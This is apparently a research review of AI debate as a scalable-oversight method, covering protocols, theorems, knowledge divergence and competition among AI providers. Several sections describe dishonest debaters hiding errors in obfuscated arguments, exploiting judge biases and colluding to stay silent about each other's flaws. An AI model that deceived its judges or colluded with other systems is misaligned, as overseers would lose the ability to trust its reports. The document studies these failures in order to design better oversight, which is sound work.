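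Both players used the same search program, which could test moves directly against the judge, so neither was a trained model. They also could not misreport a pixel. The experiment therefore shows that when all the evidence is genuine, rivals who know the truth can choose better evidence than chance would. Some lies still worked, and a 5 often passed for an 8, because the players could reveal only bright pixels and an honest player could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

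### When the judge runs out of patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyzed how a limited debate affects the debaters' incentives. In their model, called feature debate, a long list of features describes the world, and the right answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. They take turns revealing one at a time, N each, and cannot misreport them. The judge updates correctly on each revealed feature but does not account for the debaters choosing it strategically. A debater scores well if its answer is closer than its opponent's to the judge's final belief.

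Honesty wins if the right answer depends on N features or fewer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on one more feature, the final answer can be as wrong as possible.

Some questions put the honest debater at a disadvantage. Suppose a design is safe only if all ten of its parts are sound, each part has an even chance of being sound, and in fact all ten are. With five turns, the honest debater can show that five parts are sound, while the opponent uses its five turns on irrelevant features. The judge still doesn't know whether the other five parts are sound, and so gives the true claim that the design is safe a probability of 1 in 32.

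In other debates, the judge may keep changing sides until the last turn. If the question is whether the number of faulty parts is odd, for example, each newly revealed fault reverses the answer. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that sounds serious and takes several turns to explain away.

Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a debate's result as suspect if it depends on who speaks last. Suppose the judge's final estimate is 40% under one speaking order and 70% under the other. Whatever the truth is, at least one of those estimates is wrong by 15 points or more. But a debate can give the same wrong answer in both orders, so matching results don't show that the answer is right.

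Debate does much better when the pieces of evidence are independent, because the judge can then multiply the odds. Suppose the odds start even, A has three pieces of evidence that multiply them by 8, 4 and 2 in its favour, and B has three that multiply them by 4, 2 and 2 in its own. Each debater presents its strongest evidence first. After one round, the odds are 2 to 1 for A, or 67%. After two they are 4 to 1, or 80%, and the third round changes nothing. The order of speaking makes no difference, and the error is the change the unused evidence would have made. Independence also matters in the later theorems.

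### Arguments that nobody can untangle

Feature debate assumes that both debaters know everything relevant. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that can arise when they don't. Barnes and Christiano had tested debate with human debaters and judges, and had improved the rules several times to counter tricks that the dishonest side discovered. Even so, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for this.

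The standard example uses a number made by multiplying two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A claims that this number is prime. In support, A divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. B knows this because the Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find factors of that size in a reasonable time, so B cannot tell which claim is false. If B challenges a range at random, it picks a true claim nine times out of ten. A then divides that range into ten more. After three rounds, B has one chance in a thousand of having picked the false claim every time.

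A does not know where the error is, so reading A's mind would not help B find it. In Irving and colleagues' terms, lying has become easier than refuting the lie. If the judge accepts arguments in which B can't find a fault, A wins with a false claim, but if the judge rejects them, an honest debater with a long, correct argument also loses.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring A to write out its complete reasoning instead of summarizing it. B names one step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A can no longer hide an error behind a broad claim such as "this range contains no factors", because B can go through the steps one by one.

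The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. An honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem and writing out the solution would take, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

The strongest version also uses cross-examination. A debater, or the judge, can question a separate copy of the other debater that has not seen the rest of the debate. A false story is hard to keep consistent across copies that cannot confer.

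The protocol has a second form for steps that people may disagree about. Suppose A is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because its method is flawed. A must state how likely a human reader is to agree that the method is flawed, say 75%. If B objects, the judge asks a group of human raters. A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%, and B wins otherwise.

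This form also requires that if each judgement's probability moves by at most a small amount δ, the probability of the final answer moves by no more than Kδ, for some constant K. Without this limit, thousands of shifts too small to notice could add up to a different conclusion. The number of human judgements grows with K² and can be large even when K is small. In the published version of the protocol, the judge takes millions of samples to settle a dispute when K is 1. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras chose those numbers to make the proof work, and checked a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

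The method requires both debaters to process a full transcript of the argument, and it covers only questions for which people could in principle check that transcript, given enough time. It therefore loses the advantage that made the original proposal attractive, which was that a debate could go straight to the disputed point.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back summaries and gives the second debater an easier task. B, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. In the July 2026 version, a debate goes as follows.

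1. A, the prover, answers the question yes or no, and B gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
2. A says whether B's figure is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.
3. B gives probabilities for the smaller claims. A program draws "true" or "false" for each of them according to those probabilities and works out what the draws imply for the larger claim.
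4. If the result departs from B's earlier figure in the direction that A named, A gains points and B loses them. If it departs in the other direction, A pays B.
5. A chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats with that one. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of B's probabilities.

In the example of the ten ranges, one range contains a hidden factor. B can say that A's main claim is certainly false and still give each of the ten smaller claims a 90% chance of being true, because it believes that exactly one is false but cannot tell which. A must then show that one of these figures is wrong. A cannot locate the error either, so it will most likely pick a true claim, on which B is off by only 10 points. If A hides the error in ten more ranges, B's figure in the next round is off by about one point. The payments depend on how far off B's figures are, so A earns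 almost nothing from an argument in which neither side can find the error.

B can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose all ten claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. B can insist that one is false, rate each at 90%, and deny a true conclusion with little penalty. The rules therefore protect honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Here ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts, not error correlation. When the conclusion needs all ten claims, ρ is 10, and 10% doubt about each can reduce the conclusion's probability to zero. When all of 99 claims are true and the conclusion needs only a majority of them, ρ is about 2, and the same doubt about each leaves the conclusion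 at least 80% likely.

An honest prover that knows the answers and has a stable argument is therefore guaranteed an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels in the argument. Against any prover, whether or not its argument is stable, some estimator can limit the average payoff to that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. With ρ at 4 and three levels, the honest prover can expect at least 1/256. A prover that is right 60% of the time can be held to little more than 0.6/256, so lying lowers its payoff even when nobody can find the lie.

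However, the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. That factor is 512 for three claims and over a billion for ten. The proof also builds the estimator by a procedure that needs the right answers at every step, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to find one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou try to find one by training language models.

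The first version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability using each claim's probability given the claims before it, and the proof failed. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined the project, found the error and fixed it by using each claim's overall probability instead.

### What Barnes thought of it

Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, replied to the online summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She was impressed by the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. The protocol removes the reward for obfuscated lies by rejecting every unstable argument, including the true ones. It was already possible to reject both honest and dishonest arguments of the same form, and Barnes had always seen the difficulty as telling them apart.

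Irving agreed, and both also agreed that the field needed better experiments with human judges. Supporters and critics of the theory have not settled how many true claims have stable arguments. Barnes gave the example of a model that has learned to translate a language without any human translations. It may be able to identify a correct translation without being able to give a compact argument that a person could follow. She also pointed out that a mathematical proof fails if any one step fails, so it is about as unstable as an argument can be. Brown-Cohen and Irving replied, in effect, with cases where many independent pieces of evidence support a conclusion, which still holds if a few of them fail. Much of empirical science works this way, or aims to. For proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the steps and using debate for the rest.

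Barnes's objection seems right about the 2020 problem. But a protocol that rejects true claims is much safer than one that accepts false ones, and a designer can detect this failure because the prover's average score drops.

### Checking at random

The newest protocol covers the same class of questions with simpler rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that B doesn't need probabilities if a claim it picks at random has a fair chance of being false.

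Suppose debater A claims that a statistical method is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if a majority of the 99 published papers on the method are sound and support it. A says that 66 papers meet this standard. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of A's 66 claims are false. Debater B can pick one of the 66 papers at random, without an opinion about any of them, and has at least a 17/66 chance (just over 1/4) of picking one that A described falsely. If someone properly checks each chosen paper, 16 such picks would expose a false conclusion with a probability of about 99%.

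Now suppose A says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the method. One false claim among the 50 is enough to reverse the majority, and a random pick finds it with a probability of only 1/50. B would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, B can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and A then loses immediately. A loses even if exactly 50 papers do support the method, so an honest A in that position has to find a different argument.

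Fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from an older branch of complexity theory, extends this reasoning to rules other than a majority. A set of claims is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Suppose each claim has a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The
smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ, the same quantity as in prover-estimator debate. If B picks claims with probabilities proportional to the weights that achieve this minimum, it picks a false one with a probability of at least 1/ρ whenever the conclusion is false.

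In the example, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 therefore satisfies the condition, and the weights sum to 66/17, or about 3.9. For large collections in which two thirds of the papers are said to support the claim, ρ is 4. It is 50 when 50 of 99 papers are said to support the claim, and 99 for a proof with 99 necessary steps.

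One pick is usually not enough, because the judge may be unable to tell whether a paper is sound. A then has to break down the claim that it is sound as well, and B checks the sensitivity and picks again. This repeats for d levels, until the judge can decide directly. If A's original answer is false, the probability that the debate ends on a false claim or that A loses earlier is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels of 99 claims each and ρ = 4, that probability is at least 1/64.

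| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims at the bottom of the full tree | 99³ | 970,299 |
| Smallest chance that one debate exposes a false answer | 1/4³ | 1 in 64 |
| Debates needed to expose it with 99% probability | 1 − (63/64)ⁿ ≥ 0.99 | 293 |

Each debate ends with at most one human judgement, so 293 judgements can replace nearly a million. But a single debate is weak evidence, because a false answer could survive it up to 63 times out of 64. A true answer with a good argument always survives, so the advantage of honesty in one debate may be as small as 1 in 64.

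### Two strengths of guarantee

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither has to predict what the other will do. If A's answer is right and has a low-sensitivity argument, A wins by making correct claims at every level. If the answer is wrong, B's random picks work.

Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker guarantee, which applies at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator chooses the best response to it. For each dishonest prover, there is an estimator that does well against it, but that estimator may do badly against a different prover. The estimator therefore has to catch up every time the prover changes during training, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. If training reaches the equilibrium and the other conditions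 hold, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly.

The older guarantee also covers only "nearly all" questions. It concerns the average over a collection, so a prover could remain dishonest on a small fraction of them. Li and colleagues' guarantee applies to each question separately, which is a substantial improvement for somebody worried about one important question.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. Suppose every step of an argument with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different. Then a checker that has to be right with probability 1 − ε, whether the argument is sound or secretly flawed, needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgements. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%, the minimum is 63. This is because, with fewer judgements, there is always some set of errors that reverses the conclusion and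 that the checker seldom examines.

This lower bound counts both the judge's answers and B's own predictions of what a human would say. It therefore doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks a handful of steps but B has to examine the whole transcript. The bound also assumes that a protocol can consult human judgement but not examine how it works. Proofs with a thousand essential steps therefore require many real or predicted judgements under any protocol of this type, and obfuscated arguments remain a problem whatever the particular rules. To get around them, a protocol would have to exploit some regularity in how people judge or make better use of what B knows.

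### What the theorems take for granted

The protocols all end with a human judgement, and the proofs mostly assume that it is right. If the judge wrongly rejected just 1% of true claims at random, an honest A would get through all 293 debates only about 5% of the time. One could compare failure rates instead, but an honest debater's 1% would be close to the 1.6% that the theorem guarantees for a liar. A longer series of debates could distinguish the two if the judge's error rate were known and stable.

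Systematic errors are harder to handle, because repetition does not average them out. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. The prover writes the claims, so it could word them to exploit the bias. Irving replied that this could break the method, and that it was a particular worry if people used debate to assess safety research, because they would want good news. Irving and colleagues had raised a similar concern in 2018 about judges who believe what suits them, and hoped that training, better instructions or a vote among several judges might help.

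The theorems also rest on assumptions about the debaters. An honest A must know the answer to every claim it makes and be able to find an argument of the required form. Both debaters must play well and care only about winning. An equilibrium also only describes where training could settle, and training might not get there. In one failure that Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters become honest and lose the ability to refute lies because they never encounter any, and then one of them starts lying again.

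None of the theorems requires the debaters to have been trained separately, and if anything the theory has favoured similar debaters. Irving and colleagues suggested using the same weights for both sides, so that neither could tell lies too clever for the other to refute. Cross-examination relies on copies of a debater. In prover-estimator debate, the proof builds the estimator out of calls to the prover, and Irving explained in the online discussion that the argument requires the estimator to have all the knowledge the prover has. If the prover were much stronger than the estimator, or a very different model, it might find arguments that the estimator could not handle.

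These proofs leave out a disadvantage of similar debaters. In the original game, B exposes a false claim only if it can recognize it as false. Suppose that A and B are copies of one model that wrongly treats a replacement pump as always covered for exactly twelve months. If A makes this claim, B doesn't challenge it, and the judge never looks at the clause. A model from another developer might have caught the error, but errors overlap so much across developers that it might well have missed it too.

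This problem affects Li and colleagues' protocol much less. B calculates weights and uses them to pick a claim at random, without relying on its own beliefs about the claims, so a misconception it shares with A does not lower the chance of picking a false one. B can also be far weaker than A, as long as it understands the structure of the argument. The judge at the end of the chain must not share the debaters' errors, because the protocol relies on the judge to catch them.

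## What if the models know different things or want different things?

If models know different things, a debate can combine facts that no single model has. If they want different things, each has a reason to reveal what another would leave out. The theorems on zero-sum debate don't rely on either effect, since they allow both debaters to be copies of one model. Other theories do, but their results hold only under conditions that real models may not meet.

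### The angle between two models

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, asks how much debate can gain from differences in what the models know. The theory treats every answer as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The answers a model can represent fill a subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Two models' subspaces are identical if the models have the same knowledge, and otherwise lie at an angle to each other.

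Comparing subspaces with several dimensions takes several angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen. Two walls that meet in the corner of a room share the vertical line of the corner, so their first principal angle is 0°. Their horizontal directions are perpendicular, so the second is 90°.

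An answer's score is how far its arrow reaches along one fixed direction, which represents everything the judge wants. Let K be the best score that the better model can reach alone. Let η be the length of the part of the judge's direction that only the other model can add. Young assumes that debate reaches the best answer in the two subspaces combined. By Pythagoras' theorem that answer scores √(K² + η²), so the advantage of debate is

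Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

If K is 0.8, debate adds only 0.006 when η is 0.1 and 0.2 when η is 0.6. When η is small, the gain is roughly η²/(2K), so halving the gap in knowledge, η, cuts the gain to about a quarter.

If the subspaces are identical, η is zero and debate adds nothing to a method that uses one model. Young's example is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which developers train a model on an AI's ratings of its answers. Young describes the η = 0 case as one of identical training corpora, but the proof assumes identical subspaces. Two models trained on the same data can still differ in size, training method and random starting point.

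In the simplest case, all the principal angles are equal and the judge's direction lies equally close to both models' directions. Then η = K tan(θ/2), and the gain over one model depends only on the angle θ.

| Angle between the models | Gain from debate |
|---|---|
| 10° | 0.4% |
| 30° | 3.5% |
| 60° | 15.5% |
| 90° | 41.4% |

In other cases, the gain can be large even when the angle is small. Suppose each model can represent only one direction, the two directions are 10° apart, and the judge's direction is at right angles to the line midway between them. Each model scores 0.087 alone, but the formula gives their debate the maximum score of 1. To reach that score, the debaters would have to magnify the difference between their directions almost sixfold, and it is hard to see what argument could do that. The formula is therefore best read as an upper limit on what pooled knowledge could achieve.

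### Knowledge that has to be combined

Sometimes one debater has a better answer than the other. Young expects it to reveal that answer, because it would lose the debate by withholding it. In other cases, which Young calls compositional, the best answer requires knowledge from both debaters. Suppose model A has only the pump contract, with its rule about the longer of two periods, and model B has only the original guarantee, with its end date. Neither model alone can work out the answer, 10 March 2027, so a vote on their separate answers would fail too.

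A strong incentive to win can stop models from combining what they know. In Young's game, each model either contributes its knowledge or argues for its own position. Both receive the value of the final answer, and a model that argues also gets a bonus, λ. Suppose the answer is worth 10 if both contribute, 6 if both argue and 2 if only one contributes. With a bonus of 5, the payoffs to models A and B are as follows.

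| | B contributes | B argues |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 10, 10 | 2, 7 |
| A argues | 7, 2 | 11, 11 |

Model A moves first. If it contributes, B will contribute too, and A gets 10. If it argues, B will argue too, and A gets 11. So A argues, and the answer is worth 6 instead of 10. The models cooperate only if the bonus is below 4, the difference between those two values.

Both models collect the bonus even when neither beats the other, so this is not a zero-sum debate. The result is a warning about rewarding partisanship when the evidence is divided, but it doesn't prove that judged debates fail in such cases.

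Young's paper is purely theoretical, but it makes testable predictions. Each added debater should help less than the one before. Fine-tuned versions of one model should need only short debates, while models with different pre-training data should benefit from longer ones. The improvement that Zhang and colleagues found when they mixed models in a debate is consistent with the theory but does not test it.

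Measuring the angles would also be difficult. Models from different developers represent text in different spaces, and any method of lining up those spaces introduces errors. The theory fits best when one base model has been fine-tuned in several ways, so it applies least directly to independently trained models. It also assumes a judge that scores every answer perfectly.

### Opposed biases that cancel

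Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study AI systems that share the same information but have different aims. A user must choose an action a without knowing the state of the world, y. Several AI providers know more about y, and each has a utility function Uᵢ(a, y), a number for how well the outcome suits it. The user's own utility is u(a, y). The central condition, market alignment, requires weights wᵢ that are zero or more and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

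|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y

This means that some weighted average of the providers' aims must come within ε of the user's aims. The user's aims must therefore lie in or near the convex hull of the providers' aims, which is the set of all such averages, but no single provider has to be close to the user.

Suppose two drug companies each offer a doctor a medical model. Both companies want patients to do well, but each also wants to sell its own drug. Their utilities are U₁ = u + b and U₂ = u − b, where b is positive if the doctor prescribes company 1's drug and negative if the doctor prescribes company 2's. Their average is u, so ε is zero. In the table, the right drug is worth 0.7 to the doctor, the wrong one is worth 0.5, and b is 0.3 or −0.3.

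| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | Drug 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Drug 1 | Drug 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Drug 2 | Drug 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Drug 2 | Drug 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Each company prefers to sell its own drug whatever the patient needs. Suppose half the patients need each drug, neither model reveals anything, and the doctor always prescribes drug 1. The doctor's average utility is then 0.6, company 1's is 0.9 and company 2's is 0.3. If company 2's model starts telling the doctor which drug each patient needs, all three get 0.7. Company 2 gains, so silence is not an equilibrium. More generally, because the companies' utilities average to the doctor's, anything that helps the doctor must help at least one company.

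### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems, each comparing the user's result with what a perfectly aligned AI would achieve, meaning one with the user's own utility function. The theorems assume that AI providers commit to fixed behaviour in advance, as a company does when it releases a trained model. The guarantees hold in every equilibrium among the providers.

The first theorem assumes that the user talks to all the providers and makes the best possible use of what they reveal. If a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user exactly which action is best, the user does at most 2ε worse with the misaligned providers than with the aligned AI.

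Another theorem requires only that an aligned AI could teach the user roughly how good each action is. But the user must also report honest beliefs in every round and choose with some randomness, favouring the actions that seem better. The user's information and the AI's must be substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. The user's loss is then 2ε, plus a loss from the randomness and an estimation error that shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two possible actions, the paper's formulas guarantee an error of 0.05 with 95% probability only after almost 8 quadrillion rounds. Real conversations might reach that error much sooner, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

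The remaining theorem makes no assumption about the information. The user tests every provider's AI and uses only the one that gives the best results on average. The loss is again at most 2ε. This is closest to how a firm chooses a supplier, but the user has to know how good the results are, which is difficult if the answers are hard to check.

### Does the condition hold?

Averaging cancels only opposing biases. If both drug companies would also rather sell an unnecessary drug than sell nothing, that preference remains in every weighted average and raises ε.

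Biases could also cancel by chance. Collina and colleagues consider providers that all aim at the user's utility but miss it randomly and independently. With 10 actions and 10 states of the world, their formula requires 415 providers to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability, and an ε of 0.1 still permits a loss of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is conservative, and well-chosen weights could do better than the equal weights it assumes. But there are far fewer than 415 independent developers, and adding more providers would help less if their biases are as correlated as their models' errors.

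The experiments test whether a weighted combination of AIs can come closer to a person's preferences than any single AI does. In one, GPT-4.1 mini stood in for the person and rated 1,000 moral scenarios, while the same model with reworded prompts stood in for 100 AIs. The best combination had about half the error of the best single AI. In another, where the target was people's average ratings of films, the best combination had about a quarter of the error of the best single AI, but a simple average did worse than that AI. In a third, which used nine language models and people's answers to opinion polls, a weighted combination came closer to individual people's answers than the best single model did.

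These results support the idea that variety helps, but they measure average squared error, while the theorems require a limit on error that holds for every action and state. A combination of models can be close on average and still be far off on an important decision.

Collina and colleagues also simulated the version in which the user picks one provider. They used up to six providers, each represented by a table of utilities rather than a language model. The providers took turns changing their policies whenever a change would increase their own utility. The user never did worse than the theorem predicted, and in most cases did considerably better with two providers than with one.

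### Variety without competition

An appendix to the same paper shows that opposed biases are not enough if the providers ignore one another. In its example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same payoff as the judge if the judge convicts and nothing otherwise, and the defence lawyer gets it if the judge acquits and nothing otherwise. Their utilities add up to the judge's, so the condition holds exactly.

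Each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information would convict. The defence lawyer's best plan is to call every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. A defendant described as innocent is then equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. The judge hears both lawyers but gets only 5/3 on average, compared with 2 under full information.

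A prosecutor who took the defence lawyer's plan into account could double their own average payoff, from 2/3 to 4/3, by revealing the truth in every case. So asking several biased models the same question is not enough to get the benefit the theorems describe. The models or their developers must also respond to what rivals would reveal.

### When rivals reveal less

Economists have modeled such problems as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits to a rule for what to reveal and a receiver who knows the rule then acts. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that competition between senders doesn't always increase the information they reveal. In the paper's example, two drug companies each decide whether to publish full test results for their own drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half the customers always buy the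 more promising drug, and the others buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to be highly effective for them. The table gives each company's share of all customers.

| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 publishes nothing | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Company 1 publishes | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Each company's dominant strategy is to publish nothing, so customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximize their joint sales, both would publish, so in this case collusion is better for customers than competition.

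The result reverses if each company can also publish tests of its rival's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica call the general condition Blackwell-connectedness. It holds if each sender, whatever the others do, can alone produce every more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. Competition is guaranteed to reveal no less than collusion, whatever the senders want, only if this condition holds.

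Opposed aims can be less useful in a debate when the models have different information. Collina and colleagues give every provider the same information, so any of them can fill a gap that the others leave. If only model A has the contract and only model B has the guarantee, neither can reveal what the other is hiding. A designer who relies on rivalry to bring out the truth should therefore give both debaters the same evidence.

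Zero-sum competition has stronger effects. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study senders whose payoffs sum to zero and who run independent tests. Each sender can always reveal everything, so each can secure its full-disclosure payoff, and because the game is zero-sum, none can get more. If the receiver's remaining uncertainty favoured one sender, another would gain by revealing more. The receiver therefore learns the state of the world in every equilibrium, provided the senders' payoffs are "globally nonlinear", which roughly means that whenever two states remain possible, some sender cares how much more the receiver learns.

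Collina and colleagues point out that this requirement fails when there are more states than actions, and that their own theorems don't need it. But Ravindran and Cui also show that, with a finite set of actions, the receiver nearly always learns enough to choose the best one, which is all that most users need. Their result depends on the tests available, because zero-sum competition can reduce the information revealed when the senders have only a very limited choice of tests.

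Other work covers receivers who choose among senders. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), by Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, the receiver can deal with only one sender, but gets the full benefit of the information in every equilibrium if the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences. In Au and Kawai's *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender reveals information about the quality of its own proposal. The senders reveal more as their number grows and approach full disclosure as it becomes very large. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* (2021) provides some experimental support, since two competing senders who revealed information in turn disclosed more in total than a single sender.

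All these theories describe equilibria, and real providers may not reach one. Hossain and colleagues, cited by Collina and colleagues, proved that both the senders' equilibrium and the receiver's best response can be computationally hard to find. A user who cannot work out the best response may not get the benefit the theorems guarantee.

### When debaters gain by colluding

In a strictly zero-sum debate, two debaters have nothing to gain by colluding against the judge. Collusion can help them only if both benefit from something besides the verdict. Suppose each debater's work contains a flaw that the other could expose. If only one debater exposes the other's flaw, it takes 2 points from its opponent. If both speak up, the debate is a draw. If both stay silent, the debate is also a draw, but the flawed work passes, which is worth 1 point to each.

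| | B stays silent | B exposes A's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| A exposes B's flaw | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

In a single debate, exposing the flaw is a dominant strategy. The judge learns about both flaws, and each debater gets 0, although each would have gotten 1 if both had stayed silent.

Repeated debates can make mutual silence stable. Suppose that after each debate another follows with probability p, and that any exposure ends the cooperation for good. Staying silent throughout is worth 1/(1 − p) points on average, while exposing the opponent at once is worth 2. Silence is therefore stable if p is at least one half. It breaks down if both debaters know which debate is the last, because they will expose each other in that one and so have no reason to stay silent in the one before. It also breaks down if the debaters have no record of how the other behaved.

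How similar the models are may also matter. If A expects B to make the same choice as itself with probability q, silence has an expected value of 3q − 2 and exposure has one of 2 − 2q. Silence is then better when q is above 0.8, which is plausible for two copies of one model in the same position. This calculation treats A's choice as evidence about B's. Under standard game theory, that step is invalid because neither choice causes the other, and exposure remains better even against a copy. How a language model would reason here is an empirical question.

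Eric Drexler argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that designers can make collusion difficult even among very capable systems by using many systems with different knowledge, abilities and aims, restricting communication between them, and rewarding some for exposing the others. The model above supports parts of this. If the reward for exposing a silent partner rises from 2 points to 10, silence is stable only when p is at least 0.9. Using more systems also helps, because one defector can spoil a conspiracy. If each of ten systems would stay silent with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all ten stay silent only 35% of the time. If they are copies that always act alike, all ten stay silent 90% of the time.

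Eliezer Yudkowsky had taken the opposite view earlier that year in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argued that setting AIs against one another stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, because they could then make binding bargains without a shared history or open communication. The disagreement is mainly about systems far more capable than those tested so far.

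A more practical objection to Drexler's proposal is that current models may not be diverse enough for it to work. Their errors overlap, although this overlap concerns wrong answers, not willingness to collude. Rewarding systems for exposing flaws also requires someone to check the accusations, because a system could otherwise earn rewards by inventing flaws.

### Agreement as a method

Equilibrium can also be used to compute an answer. A language model may answer a question one way and then reject that answer when asked whether it is correct. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) turns these two uses of the model into two players, a generator and a discriminator. Both players are the same LLaMA model, so they are not independently trained.

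A coin toss determines whether the generator must signal "correct" or "incorrect", and the generator picks an answer from a fixed list. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses the result of the toss. Both players get a point if the guess is right, so they gain by agreeing on which answers count as correct, whether or not those answers are true. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, they could agree that "Nairobi" means correct and "Honolulu" means incorrect. They would win every time, so this false agreement is an equilibrium.

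To avoid such outcomes, Jacob and colleagues subtract a penalty from each player's payoff:

payoff = probability of a right guess − λ × distance from the player's starting probabilities

The starting probabilities come from the language model, and λ here sets the strength of the penalty. The players adjust their strategies over 5,000 rounds, which takes about a fifth of a second because the model doesn't generate any new text. If Honolulu starts out more probable in both roles, the players settle on it, but if Nairobi starts out more probable in both, the penalty keeps them on that wrong answer.

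On a set of difficult school science questions, the larger LLaMA model scored 51.9% as a plain generator, 48.5% as a discriminator and 61.4% with the equilibrium method. Much of that gain came from comparing how likely the model was to give an answer when asked for a correct one and when asked for an incorrect one, which scored 59.3% by itself. On school mathematics, the equilibrium method scored 23.0%, against 22.5% for a majority vote over the same 20 attempts.

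In *Truth or Deceit?*, Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024) show how many false agreements are possible. The players in their game win by ranking the candidate answers in the same order, so every possible order is an equilibrium, and four candidates give 24 equilibria. The researchers call it collusion when an equilibrium is unrelated to correctness, and they require the generator to behave differently when told to be correct than when told to be incorrect. This rules out meaningless signals, but the Nairobi agreement would still pass because it uses a different answer for each instruction. The starting probabilities still have to favour the truth.

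*From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses several models but avoids most of the exchange between them. A coordinator model sends three others a short strategy, they answer separately, and the coordinator combines their answers. A small network attached to each answering model sets the randomness of that model's word choice and its penalty for repetition. Training adjusts these networks towards a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player does as well as it can given its beliefs about what the others know and will do.

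The reward has three parts: similarity to the coordinator's final answer, performance on the task, and contribution to the group. Only the task score ties the equilibrium directly to correct answers. On competition mathematics, the system scored 81.5% with all three parts and 74.3% when rewarded only for matching the coordinator. A three-round debate with the same model, LLaMA 3.1 70B, scored 71.6% and used about a third more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The debaters had no comparable training, so the equilibrium alone may not explain the difference. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 11.2% over existing multi-model methods, but the results section gives that figure for the gain over Tree of Thoughts, a search method. The gain over rStar, which the paper classes as a multi-model method, was 6.4%.

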